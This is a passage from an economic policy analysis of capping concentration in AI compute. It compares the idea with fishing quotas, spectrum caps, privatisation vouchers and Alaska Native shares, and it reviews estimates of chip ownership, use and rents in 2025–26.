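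People outside Canada share these views. In 1990 Robert Shiller, Maxim Boycko and Vladimir Korobov asked people in Moscow and New York whether it was fair for flower sellers to raise their prices on a holiday, and about two thirds in each city said no. But business training seems to make a difference. In his book *Misbehaving* (2015), Thaler reports that 76% of his MBA students found the higher price for snow shovels acceptable. The people who negotiate compute contracts are probably more like those students than like the residents of Toronto.

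A price that most people consider fair may still allocate goods badly. If the store keeps its price at $15, the shovels go to whoever arrives first, not necessarily to those who need them most. A cloud company that could not raise its rents in a shortage would have to choose among customers some other way, and it might well favour the largest. A fair-price condition would then also need a rule about who gets served.

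### Opinion on AI companies and the government

General polls on AI find that Americans want more regulation but doubt that the government will regulate well. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports an August 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults. In that survey, 58% were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more concerned that it would go too far. Yet 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly.

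In spring 2025 the polling company Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two priorities. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent wanted faster development even if that meant fewer rules.

These questions were about AI regulation in general, and a person who wants safety rules may still oppose a cap on how many chips one company can buy. The answers also predate the limits on chip sales and model access introduced in 2026. But Pew's figures suggest that the public would initially have little trust in an official with wide discretion over who may buy compute, which is one more reason to prefer published rules.

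## Other markets in which transfers were capped or left free

The volunteers in those experiments risked only a few euros. Governments have tried similar rules with far more at stake, when they handed out fishing quotas, radio licences, privatisation vouchers and shares in Alaska Native corporations and had to decide whether the holders could sell them. A natural experiment compares similar groups that happen to live under different rules. These cases are only rough natural experiments, because technology and politics changed along with the rules. But they cover decades, and the people involved had strong reasons to look for ways round a limit.

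### Fishing quotas

In a catch share system, the authorities limit the total weight of fish that boats may land in a year and divide that total into shares. A holder with 1% of a 200,000-tonne total may land 2,000 tonnes. If holders can sell their shares, owners of efficient boats usually buy out the rest. The fleet shrinks and fishing becomes cheaper, which is much of the purpose, but fewer people control a public resource.

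American law requires the regional councils that design fishing quota programmes to cap each holder's share, so that nobody acquires an "excessive share", but it lets the councils choose the cap. Under the US Code, a quota share creates no "right, title, or interest" in the fish, so the government can tighten a limit later without compensating the holders. A company that has bought its chips would have a much stronger claim to compensation.

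Alaska introduced tradeable quotas for halibut and sablefish in 1995 with very tight limits. In the main halibut areas, nobody may normally use more than 0.5% of the shares, so there must be at least 200 holders. Most buyers of shares must also be on board when their fish are caught. About 4,800 people and companies received halibut shares at the start. Even under the cap, the number of holders fell by roughly half over the next 20 years, but no company came close to dominating the fishery.

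Iceland made its quotas freely tradeable in 1991, when the ten largest companies held 24% of the total. *Cross-ownership in the Icelandic seafood industry*, a report by the Icelandic food research institute Matís, finds that the ten largest now hold 57.7% and the twenty largest 76.8%. No company may hold more than 12% in the main system, so nine companies could legally own the entire quota. The cap has still left room for small firms. The Icelandic Times' *Four Hundred Thousand Million* counts 377 companies with quota in the 2025–26 fishing year, the largest with 9.16%.

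The difference between Alaska and Iceland is not due entirely to their ceilings. Alaska's halibut boats are small, while much of Iceland's catch comes from trawlers and factories that, according to Matís, only larger companies can afford. The American clam fishery off the Atlantic coast is a useful third case because it began in 1990 with no numerical limit. Its surf clam fleet shrank by more than half within a few years.

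*Efficiency Costs of Social Objectives in Tradable Permit Programs* (Kroetz, Sanchirico and Lew, 2015) estimates that restrictions on Alaska's fishing shares cost the halibut fishery 25% of its potential profit and the sablefish fishery 9%. The estimates come from comparing shares that carry many restrictions with shares that carry few. They cover all the restrictions together, including rules on boat size, so the cap alone costs less.

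One of the two main ways fishing companies have got round the limits is to lease or pool quota. When Alaska divided up its Bering Sea crab in 2005, it limited most owners to 1% of the shares in the two largest fisheries. But it also let owners form cooperatives, which were exempt from the limit on how much one boat could catch. Ownership remained widely spread, but the number of boats in the red king crab fishery fell from about 250 to 89 in a single season, and many crew members lost their jobs.

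The other way is to hold quota through related companies. According to the Directorate of Fisheries' *Combined catch share of fishing vessels in ownership of companies and individuals*, no Icelandic company exceeded 12%, but the directorate had not yet combined the holdings of related parties. Samherji had 7.27% and Síldarvinnslan, which Samherji partly owns, had 6.87%, for a total of more than 14%. Iceland's Competition Authority has repeatedly examined the links between them, according to FiskerForum's *Competition Authority eyes Samherji position*. A committee that reviewed the ceiling in 2019 nevertheless recommended counting a company's quota toward its owner's total only if the owner has a majority of the shares, according to an earlier Matís report. The committee also proposed that companies with more than 6% of the quota disclose their cross-ownership.

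Enforcement matters as much as the definition. In FiskerForum's *Contrasting attitudes to quota ownership limits*, the Icelandic critic Sigurjón Thórðarson complains that Iceland's authorities give offenders time to get back below the limit, whereas a Danish court made a fisherman and his companies pay millions of kroner and give up fishing rights. One large Icelandic operator got back below the limit by moving quota to another large company.

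A compute cap would need to avoid both loopholes. If it counted only chips a company owns, it would miss most of what OpenAI and Anthropic use, and a majority-ownership test would ignore Amazon's and Google's minority stakes in Anthropic. Fishing is a weaker guide to the harms of a compute cap, which might reduce the supply of compute because large buyers pay for new data centres. A cap on fishing quota can waste fish or effort, but it cannot reduce the number of fish on offer because the authorities fix the total catch.

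### Radio spectrum

Mobile phone companies need licences to use radio spectrum, and a company with too little spectrum has to build more masts or offer worse service. Spectrum is more like compute than fish are, because rivals need the same input and a large firm may gain by keeping it from them.

In 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limited each company to 45 of the roughly 180 megahertz of radio spectrum then available for mobile services in any area, which left room for at least four competitors in each. In 2001 the FCC voted to end the cap in January 2003 and review large spectrum purchases individually instead.

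The United States had six national mobile companies when the cap ended and four by the end of 2005. A merger in 2020 left three. The FCC's index of concentration, on which a monopoly scores 10,000, rose from about 2,150 in 2003 to about 2,850 in 2008. Repealing the cap made these mergers easier, although each also had to pass a competition review. Customers did not obviously suffer at first. The price per minute of calls kept falling and networks kept growing, though nobody knows whether prices would have fallen faster with six companies.

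By 2013 the FCC was preparing to auction frequencies that television stations would give up. Low frequencies like these travel further and pass through walls more easily, and Verizon and AT&T already held 73% of the low-frequency spectrum in use. In its *Ex Parte Submission of the United States Department of Justice* (2013), the US Department of Justice advised the FCC to make sure that the smaller national networks could buy some of the new spectrum. It distinguished the "use value" of spectrum from its foreclosure value, which is the value of keeping it from rivals, and warned that a large company might buy spectrum and leave it idle. The department proposed assuming that new spectrum would do the most good if the largest companies' rivals held it, unless there was compelling evidence that the largest companies already used their spectrum efficiently and still lacked capacity.

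That assumption would be easier to rebut for compute, because the leading AI developers can often show that they are short of chips. Officials therefore could not infer much from the size of a purchase, and would have to look for idle machines or for contracts that bar the seller from supplying anyone else.

The advice started a dispute in which most of the experts had a client or an ally. The Phoenix Center, a Washington research group, argued that foreclosure value did not justify designing an auction to favour Sprint and T-Mobile. T-Mobile then commissioned a rebuttal from the economist Jonathan Baker, according to eWeek's *T-Mobile Disputes Phoenix Spectrum Report, Backs DOJ Advice*. Marx (2013), a former chief economist of the FCC, argued in a study on Verizon's website that theory and evidence contradicted the fear of foreclosure and that bidding limits would reduce revenue. The Justice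 Department held to its view, and its competition chief, William Baer, called low frequencies a "competitively critical input", according to Next TV's *DOJ Reiterates Support for Low-Band Auction Rules*.

As a compromise, the FCC in 2014 reserved up to 30 megahertz in each area for companies that had little low-frequency spectrum there. The reserve took effect only after bidding had raised enough money. The auction ended in 2017 and raised about $19.8 billion. T-Mobile spent $8 billion and gained low-frequency coverage of the whole country. AT&T spent less than $1 billion, and Verizon bought nothing.

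Verizon did not try to buy the unreserved licences, but this does not settle whether the reserve was necessary. Opponents of the reserve can argue that a company intent on shutting out its rivals would have tried. However, buying spectrum to shut out a rival is worthwhile only if it works, and once the reserve assured T-Mobile of some spectrum, Verizon had little reason to pay to keep the rest from it.

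In its 2018 auction, Britain's regulator, Ofcom, capped each company's total holdings at 37% of the country's mobile spectrum. A second cap, on spectrum that was ready for use, kept the largest holder, BT's subsidiary EE, out of one of the two bands on sale. O2, which had the least spectrum relative to its number of customers, bought all of that band. Three, the smallest network, had sued to lower the 37% cap to 30%, and BT had sued to loosen it. The courts rejected both claims, but the litigation delayed the auction by several months.

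Delay can be the greatest harm from such rules. Hazlett and Muñoz's *A Welfare Analysis of Spectrum Allocation Policies* (2009) compared 28 countries and found that phone calls were cheaper where companies had more spectrum. The benefit to customers was many times larger than anything a government could gain from a better-designed auction. The worst delay followed an American attempt to help small firms, for which the FCC reserved a set of licences in 1996. A new company, NextWave, won many of them with bids of $4.7 billion but could not pay. It went bankrupt in 1998 and fought the FCC in court until 2003, and the spectrum went unused for years.

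Limits can lower revenue by removing rich bidders, as Marx argued, or raise it by attracting bidders who would otherwise not take part. Ayres and Cramton (1996), in *Deficit Reduction Through Diversity*, studied an auction of paging licences in which the FCC gave discounts to firms owned by women and minorities. They estimated that the discounts raised revenue by 12%, because the favoured firms forced the others to bid higher.

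A reserve also needs a rule on resale. Canada set aside spectrum for newcomers in 2008 and barred them from selling it to established companies for five years. The cable company Shaw bought some, never built a mobile network with it, and in 2013 agreed to sell it to Rogers, the largest mobile company, once the ban expired. A newcomer that received compute under a priority rule could do the same, so a temporary ban on resale may only postpone concentration.

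### Privatisation vouchers

Russia's privatisation gave a valuable right to everybody, whereas most traders in fishing and radio are companies that know what they are buying. From October 1992, nearly 150 million citizens could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. They could exchange it for shares in state companies, put it in an investment fund or sell it to anyone. The government put no limit on how many vouchers one person could buy because it wanted a market to develop quickly.

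Prices were rising by more than 2,000% a year, and few people had any idea what a share in a factory was worth. Many people immediately sold their vouchers to bulk traders outside metro stations, usually for between $4 and $20 each. Even at $20, all the vouchers together were worth only about $3 billion, yet they bought a sizeable part of Russian industry. Millions of other people handed their vouchers to funds, many of which collapsed or disappeared. A few buyers did very well, such as the businessman Kakha Bendukidze, who used vouchers to acquire a large stake in Uralmash, a huge engineering works.

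But control became concentrated less through resale than through the way shares were first sold. Most companies chose an option that let their managers and workers buy 51% of the shares cheaply before anyone else could. By 1994 these insiders held about two thirds of the shares in a typical privatised company, while voucher auctions usually accounted for less than a third. Many managers later bought out their workers.

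Russia's oligarchs, the handful of businessmen who came to control its oil and metals, rose mostly after the vouchers expired in mid-1994 and by a different route, though people often blame the vouchers. In late 1995 the government, short of money before an election, borrowed from a few banks and pledged its remaining stakes in some of the best companies as security. It never repaid the loans. The banks that organised the auctions for these stakes mostly won them, often with bids barely above the minimum. One bank obtained 38% of Norilsk Nickel, a giant metals producer, for $170.1 million, against a starting price of $170 million.

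These loans-for-shares deals involved stakes that the state still owned, so a ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented them, but honest auctions with outside bidders might have. Some of the bankers had made money by trading vouchers, but they had also profited from holding government deposits and speculating on currencies. The political scientist Daniel Treisman argued in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (2010) that even these deals explain less of the oligarchs' wealth than people suppose. It is fair to say that free resale led millions of poor people to sell their vouchers for very little, and that buyers with cash and better information got most of the value.

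The Czech programme shows that banning sales would not have been enough either. For 1,000 crowns, about a week's wages, a citizen could register a book of points and bid them for shares in two rounds between 1992 and 1994. People could not sell their points, but they could entrust them to an investment fund. Viktor Kožený advertised that his Harvard funds, which had no connection with the university, would pay investors ten times their outlay within about a year, and other funds made similar promises. In the first round, people gave the funds about 70% of all points, and the dozen or so largest groups, most of them run by banks, received more than half.

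Czech law limited each fund group to 20% of any one company. Some managers avoided the limit by turning their funds into ordinary holding companies, and a number of them then stripped the assets, a practice the Czechs called tunnelling. Citizens still owned their shares in the funds but had little say over what the managers did. A limit on compute therefore has to apply to whoever directs its use, whatever the contract calls the arrangement.

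### Shares that holders could not sell

Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's indigenous peoples in 1971 with the failure of an earlier policy in mind. From 1887 the government had divided many reservations into private plots, and Native Americans lost tens of millions of acres once they could sell the land or had to pay tax on it. In Alaska, Congress gave about 44 million acres and $962.5 million to twelve new regional corporations and around 200 new village corporations. Each of roughly 80,000 people received 100 shares in a regional corporation, and most received village shares too. Shareholders could not sell either kind for 20 years.

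As 1991 approached, many Alaska Natives feared that outsiders would buy the shares and get the land with them. In 1987 Congress amended the law so that the ban on sales would continue indefinitely, rather than expire, unless the holders of a majority of a corporation's voting shares chose to lift it. Shareholders may leave their shares to heirs or give them to close relatives, and creditors cannot seize the shares.

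The majority vote addresses a problem that also arises with exclusive contracts. If shareholders could sell separately, each might expect the others to sell and rush to sell before someone else took control of the corporation. All of them might sell even though most would have preferred to keep it. A vote lets them decide together, and the regional corporations' shareholders have kept the ban on sales.

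As a result, Alaska Natives still control some of the largest private landholdings in the state. Many receive dividends, and the corporations provide scholarships and jobs. But a shareholder who needs money for a house or surgery can't sell her shares or borrow against them. Children born after 1971 received no shares unless they inherited some or their corporation voted to issue new ones.

The ban also protected poor managers, because nobody could buy a badly run corporation and replace them, and the owners had no share price to judge them by. The economist Steve Colt estimated in *Alaska Natives and the "New Harpoon"* (2001) that the twelve regional corporations lost about $380 million in their own businesses between 1973 and 1993, or about 80% of their starting cash. Income from natural resources made up some of the loss, and in the late 1980s Congress allowed the corporations to raise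 more money by selling their tax losses to profitable companies. Inexperience and remote locations explain part of the poor record, so the lack of a share market can't explain all of it.

### Universal basic compute

In May 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested a kind of voucher for AI. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* (2024) reports that he called it "universal basic compute". Everyone would get a share of the computing capacity that runs GPT-7, then a hypothetical future model. According to TechSpot, people could use their share, resell it or donate it to someone doing cancer research. Altman had long supported a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and thought compute might work better.

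Altman returned to the idea in a July 2025 podcast, described in *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* (Harvey, 2025). This version would divide part of the world's AI capacity equally among everyone on Earth, and each person could use their share, sell it or pool it with others. Altman called the idea crazy. He said he preferred "universal basic wealth" to a monthly cheque because people want a stake in the future.

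More recent proposals have moved towards company shares. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, quotes Altman as favouring collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else". OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggested a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and other firms and could pay the returns to citizens, according to Futurism. In July 2026 Altman floated a plan for leading AI companies to give 5% of their shares to an American fund, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*.

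Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value the 5% stakes in six companies at about $800 billion, or roughly $2,400 for each American. They object that the fund would gradually sell all its shares, and would prefer a permanent fund that spends only its returns, like Norway's. In October 2026 Anthropic promised 5% of its own shares to a fund it would set up itself. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, replied that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public, and pledged one SpaceX share to every child in America, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). Musk's plan is closest to the Russian voucher, at least if the children can sell their shares. Under Anthropic's plan the company would run the fund, and Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share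 their wealth* notes that the AI companies have not yet decided who will choose the beneficiaries.

None of these plans has tested what people would do with compute they could resell. The voucher record suggests that most would sell, since few have a use for much computing capacity. If the public received 20% of all capacity and resold three quarters of it to the largest developers, the developers would regain 15% and the public would control only 5%. Unrestricted resale would make the scheme a way of sharing income, which may be well worth doing but would hardly reduce anyone's power over AI.

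Sellers would probably get a better deal than the Russians did. AI companies publish prices for model access, so a holder could look up what a slice was worth. A new allotment would also arrive every year, so someone who sold one too cheaply would lose only that year's value. That protection would disappear if people could sell future allotments. A family in debt might then sell 20 years of compute for cash today, much as Russians sold a lasting claim on industry to buy groceries.

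A complete ban on resale, like the one on shares in Alaska Native corporations, is a poor fit for compute. Shareholders can collect dividends without ever selling their shares, but computing time that goes unused is lost. A farmer with no use for AI would get nothing from the scheme, and the machines might stand idle. A better rule would let people sell each year's compute but not their right to future years' compute, just as Native shareholders can spend their dividends but must keep their shares.

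Pooling is harder to regulate. A hundred thousand people who combined their slices for cancer research would be doing what Altman hoped for, but the same freedom would let a company collect slices with an advertisement like Kožený's. A cap on how many slices one organisation may direct, whether it has bought them or holds them for other people, would allow the research pool while limiting the company. It would also lower the price sellers receive, because the richest bidders would have to stop buying at the limit.

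A slice of compute also gives its holder much less control than a share in a Native corporation, whose shareholders elect the board. Someone with a slice of GPT-7 could ask it questions, but OpenAI would still own the model, decide what it may answer and set the terms of service. Even a competitor that bought millions of slices could only use the model, and would need other machines to train its own. Weeks also objects that private schemes of this kind make people dependent on companies for what they should receive as citizens, and concludes that redistribution needs legislation and progressive taxes.

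## Who holds AI compute, and what large purchases do to other buyers

To cap compute, an authority would first need to know how much each company has, which companies rarely publish. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, which bases them on financial reports, analysts' figures and the size of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

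### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

Epoch AI divides chip designers' revenue by the average chip price to get a rough number of chips sold, then divides those chips among the buyers. Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to assign because the two companies kept nearly all of them until the end of 2025. Nvidia's are harder because Nvidia tells investors what share of its data centre revenue comes from its largest customers as a group, usually about half, but not how much each of them buys.

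Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides up that half using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's total capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13% because, if it had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia's share of Meta's budget would have shrunk just as Meta was spending more on AI.

Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with slightly different inputs and reports the range that covers the middle 90% of results, which for Google is 4.25 million to 5.85 million H100-equivalents. The true errors could be larger, since most of the analysts' breakdowns date from 2024 or early 2025. The figures also leave out chips that smugglers took into China, which Epoch AI puts at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Including the high estimate would raise the Chinese share from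 5% to about 13%.

Epoch AI's ownership figures stop at December 2025, but it has newer estimates of the world total. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on those estimates, says that the total peak speed of the world's AI chips grew 2.6 times between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Their capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times. The difference comes mostly from Nvidia's newest chips. A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, yet Epoch AI's model gives it eight times the agent capacity of an H200, which has the same peak speed as an H100. (In a test with one real AI model, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted speed.) A cap in H100-equivalents would therefore let buyers of the newest chips acquire too much agent capacity.

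### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute leading AI developers were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned it, so it covers developers that rent, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
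| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported of the top three. The company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts of power, and Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from that using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill gives almost the same number, 1.64 million.

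The figure for Anthropic depends on a memo in which OpenAI, its main competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could each explain part of the difference. For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with Google's 4.98 million H100-equivalents, assumes that 69% of them were already running, and assigns 46% of those to DeepMind. The 46% is largely guesswork and could be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

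Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies had sold about 20 million by then, but installing them takes time. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The five developers' share was therefore 38% in the first case and 51% in the second. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that they probably used less than half of the world's compute, which is likely but depends on installation time. Much of the rest is used to recommend posts and advertisements on social media, run open-weight models (which anyone can download) or serve smaller developers.

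### What a 15% cap would catch

If a law barred any company from holding more than 15% of the world's AI compute, and "holding" meant owning, the limit would be 3 million H100-equivalents. Google would be about 2 million over it, OpenAI would be free to grow, and Microsoft would be close to the limit. Microsoft accounts for about a fifth of Nvidia's data centre revenue, and a fifth of the 13 million or more H100-equivalents that Nvidia had sold is roughly 14% of the world total, before counting Microsoft's chips from AMD.

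If "hold" means "use", the answers change. Assuming installation takes three months, DeepMind used about 10% of the compute that was running, and OpenAI used about 11%. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would therefore be under the limit even though its parent company is over it. If installation takes six months, OpenAI's share is 14.5%, and the top of its range would be over the limit. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on machines that may add up to a quarter to OpenAI's total. Counting those machines would put OpenAI at 14% if installation takes three months, or 18% if it takes six.

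A cap on ownership limits the companies that can raise rents or cut off a customer, while a cap on use limits those that can train and run the largest models. A law could include both. Amazon's campus in Indiana would then count twice, as compute that Amazon owns and as compute that Anthropic uses, but this does no harm if ownership and use have separate limits.

### Could two developers take most of it?

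OpenAI and Anthropic together used something like 20% of the running compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute every year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI asks what would happen if both developers kept up OpenAI's pace and the total kept tripling. Their joint share would grow by a third each year, so that after *t* years it would be

20% × (4/3)^*t*.

It would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. If nobody scraps old chips, the same assumptions imply how much of each year's new compute the two would have to obtain.

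| Years from the end of 2025 | Their share of all compute | Their share of that year's new compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

In the sixth year they would need more new chips than the whole industry makes, so the trend must end by then, and probably earlier. Epoch AI calls the projection naive and offers it as an illustration.

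A lack of money may be the first thing to stop the leading developers from quadrupling their compute. Once they use most of the world's compute, they can keep quadrupling theirs only if the whole industry's compute grows as fast. Epoch AI expects total spending on AI chips and data centres to reach perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and calculates that sustaining this growth would require that spending to more than double every year. It thinks that is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

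Signs of strain had appeared by November 2026. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle were spending more on investment than their operations brought in, and that OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest funding round but got $11 billion. Anthropic's revenue was still growing, but much more slowly in the third quarter than in the second. But the five big owners' capital spending reached $230 billion in the third quarter, 118% more than a year earlier. In May, Epoch AI had expected growth of about 70%.

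A small change in growth rates would also change the result substantially. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 implies that its power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. If chips keep improving as before and total compute triples each year, OpenAI's compute would then grow about 3.3-fold a year, only a tenth faster than the total. At that pace, a developer's share takes six or seven years to double. The projection is therefore a poor forecast of when two buyers will dominate, though it shows how quickly they could.

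### Rents in 2026

The rent for an AI chip normally falls as newer chips come out, but it rose in the winter of 2025–26. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of 38%. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that also helps AI developers find chips to rent. A university that rented 200 chips around the clock for six months would have paid about $570,000 more at the March price than at the October price. In May, Epoch AI put the rise since the start of the year at about 30% and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes.

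There is good evidence that large developers contributed. They dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, where a single deal can cover 24,000 to 48,000 or more Nvidia GB300 chips. SemiAnalysis found that they had also begun to take the shorter contracts that smaller companies usually seek. They were also renewing their leases on old H100s, so chips that smaller customers might have expected to become available never returned to the market.

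But SemiAnalysis also names causes unrelated to the largest buyers. AI image and video generators had become popular, open-weight models were in heavy use, and some data centre operators had delayed their plans because memory chips were expensive.

A rough calculation suggests that one developer could hardly have caused the rise in rents alone. If other users cut their use by 5% when rents rise by 10%, then a 30% rise requires somebody to take 15% of the supply away from them. Even in Epoch AI's projection, OpenAI and Anthropic together gain only about seven percentage points in a year. But the 5% figure is invented, and the chips on offer at any moment are a small part of the total. By March, customers had booked everything due to come online before August or September. In such a thin market, a single large order can move the price much further than its share of world compute suggests.

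Short-term rents for H100s and B200s, however, fell as much as 23% below their January level in the first quarter and then recovered in the spring, according to data from Ornn, a compute trading platform, described in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). So the 30% rise in early 2026 did not reach every kind of customer at the same time.

Short-term rents also rose steeply later in the year. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that the H100's hourly rent rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September, apparently because companies that couldn't get newer chips settled for old ones. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that by the autumn, rents were above their January levels by 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100. The Russian report gives 143% and 54% from the same source, so neither pair is exact. None of these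 figures separates the effect of big buyers from that of scarce electricity or a general rise in demand. Higher rents are also a pecuniary externality, which is not normally a reason to intervene.

### The lease of Colossus 1

Anthropic's lease of the whole Colossus 1 data centre looks like the clearest case of one buyer shutting others out. Before the deal in May 2026, Anthropic was short of compute and had tightly limited its customers' usage, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). The building has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI counts as 276,000 H100-equivalents. The price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). That fee also covers part of a second data centre, Colossus 2. If it covered only Colossus 1, it would come to about $6.20 per H100-equivalent an hour. The real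 rate must be lower, but Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic paid well above the market price.

Anthropic's customers benefited because the company doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool for most paying subscribers and raised its API limits, according to its announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*.

Buyers who lost out from the lease are harder to identify. Colossus 1 had less than 2% of the world's running compute, and xAI had built it for its own models, so universities weren't waiting to use it. The lease may have made chips easier to find elsewhere, because Anthropic would otherwise have looked for them on the open market. Other customers lost something only if xAI would have rented out the capacity in smaller blocks, and nothing public suggests that it planned to.

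The lease did change the balance among the leading developers. The building held nearly half of the compute xAI was using at the end of 2025, and it went to a developer that already had about twice as much. But xAI was still competing, as it was expanding Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. An authority worried about rents would have little reason to stop such a lease, but one worried about the number of strong developers would at least want to know about it.

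### Nvidia's largest customers

A few buyers also account for much of Nvidia's business. Epoch AI's best estimates are that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google 9% each, and Oracle 7% or 8%. Some of the chips those companies buy are then rented to the same tenant. Nvidia told investors that one "AI research and deployment company" had generated a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from its customers, and Epoch AI thinks this company is very likely OpenAI.

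Large buyers get somewhat better terms. SemiAnalysis found that hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less per server than smaller clouds. Bulk discounts of that size are common in many industries, but in a business with thin margins they could still decide who wins a customer. AMD appears to depend on even fewer buyers. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta and Microsoft accounted for about 80% of purchases of its main AI chip in 2024, though Epoch AI considers that estimate rather high.

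It is unclear how much any of these companies reduced the supply for others, because Nvidia doesn't publish who waited or for how long. Nvidia benefits from having more customers, and Epoch AI notes that it invests in smaller cloud companies partly to avoid depending on a few powerful ones. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to the big five, whose share of data centre revenue fell from about 60% to just over half.

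### OpenAI's memory agreements

In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the three companies that make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. The target was 900,000 wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) a month for OpenAI's planned data centres, or up to 40% of world DRAM production according to press reports at the time.

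Memory prices then rose sharply. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that contract prices for two common types of DRAM were heading for four and five times their level of a year before. SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* later put the rise in memory prices at sixfold over a year. *Friday Charts*, a financial newsletter from Blockworks, put the rise in DRAM prices at tenfold by July. People who had nothing to do with AI paid more for laptops and phones. Server makers raised their prices by more than the memory had cost them, and some data centre operators then delayed or abandoned projects, which helped push up the price of renting chips.

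Memory prices had already been rising for several quarters when they rose sharply in January 2026, which suggests that the letters of intent were not the cause. A letter of intent is also not a purchase, and OpenAI, with 11% to 15% of the world's running AI compute, cannot have been using close to 40% of the world's DRAM that winter. Other AI companies were buying heavily too, and the fast memory in AI chips takes up more factory space per unit of storage than ordinary memory.

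The letters could still have raised prices by changing people's expectations. A phone maker that read about one customer's claim on 40% of future output had good reason to order early and to order more than it needed. Nobody has measured this effect. If it was large, a rule that applied only to completed purchases would have missed it, and an authority would have needed to know about the letters themselves.

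### Evidence that other buyers can still get compute

Many chips sit idle for a time, but there is little sign that their owners are keeping them from rivals. Between a fifth and two fifths of the compute that companies had sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running, mostly because installation takes months. CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months in early 2025 to weeks by the end of the year. A chip costs $30,000 to $40,000 or more, so leaving large numbers of them unused to hurt a competitor would be very expensive. SemiAnalysis also heard of tenants who divided up their clusters and sublet the parts, although others refused to give up any capacity in case they couldn't get it back.

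New suppliers have grown quickly. CoreWeave had 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023 and about 520,000 two years later. SpaceX now rents chips to Google as well as to Anthropic. But new suppliers aren't necessarily cheap. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that Nebius, one of the larger newcomers, raised its rates for short-term GPU rental by 17% to 21% in October 2026. The established suppliers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also still hold most of the wider cloud market, which includes ordinary computing. They took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026).

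In Epoch AI's projection, the share of the world's compute belonging to everyone other than OpenAI and Anthropic falls from 80% to 59% in two and a half years. Total compute grows more than fifteenfold, so those others end up with about eleven times as much as they started with. This would help a hospital that needs a fixed amount of computing, but a developer that has to keep up with OpenAI would be worse off because it would have a smaller share of the compute the two companies use to compete.

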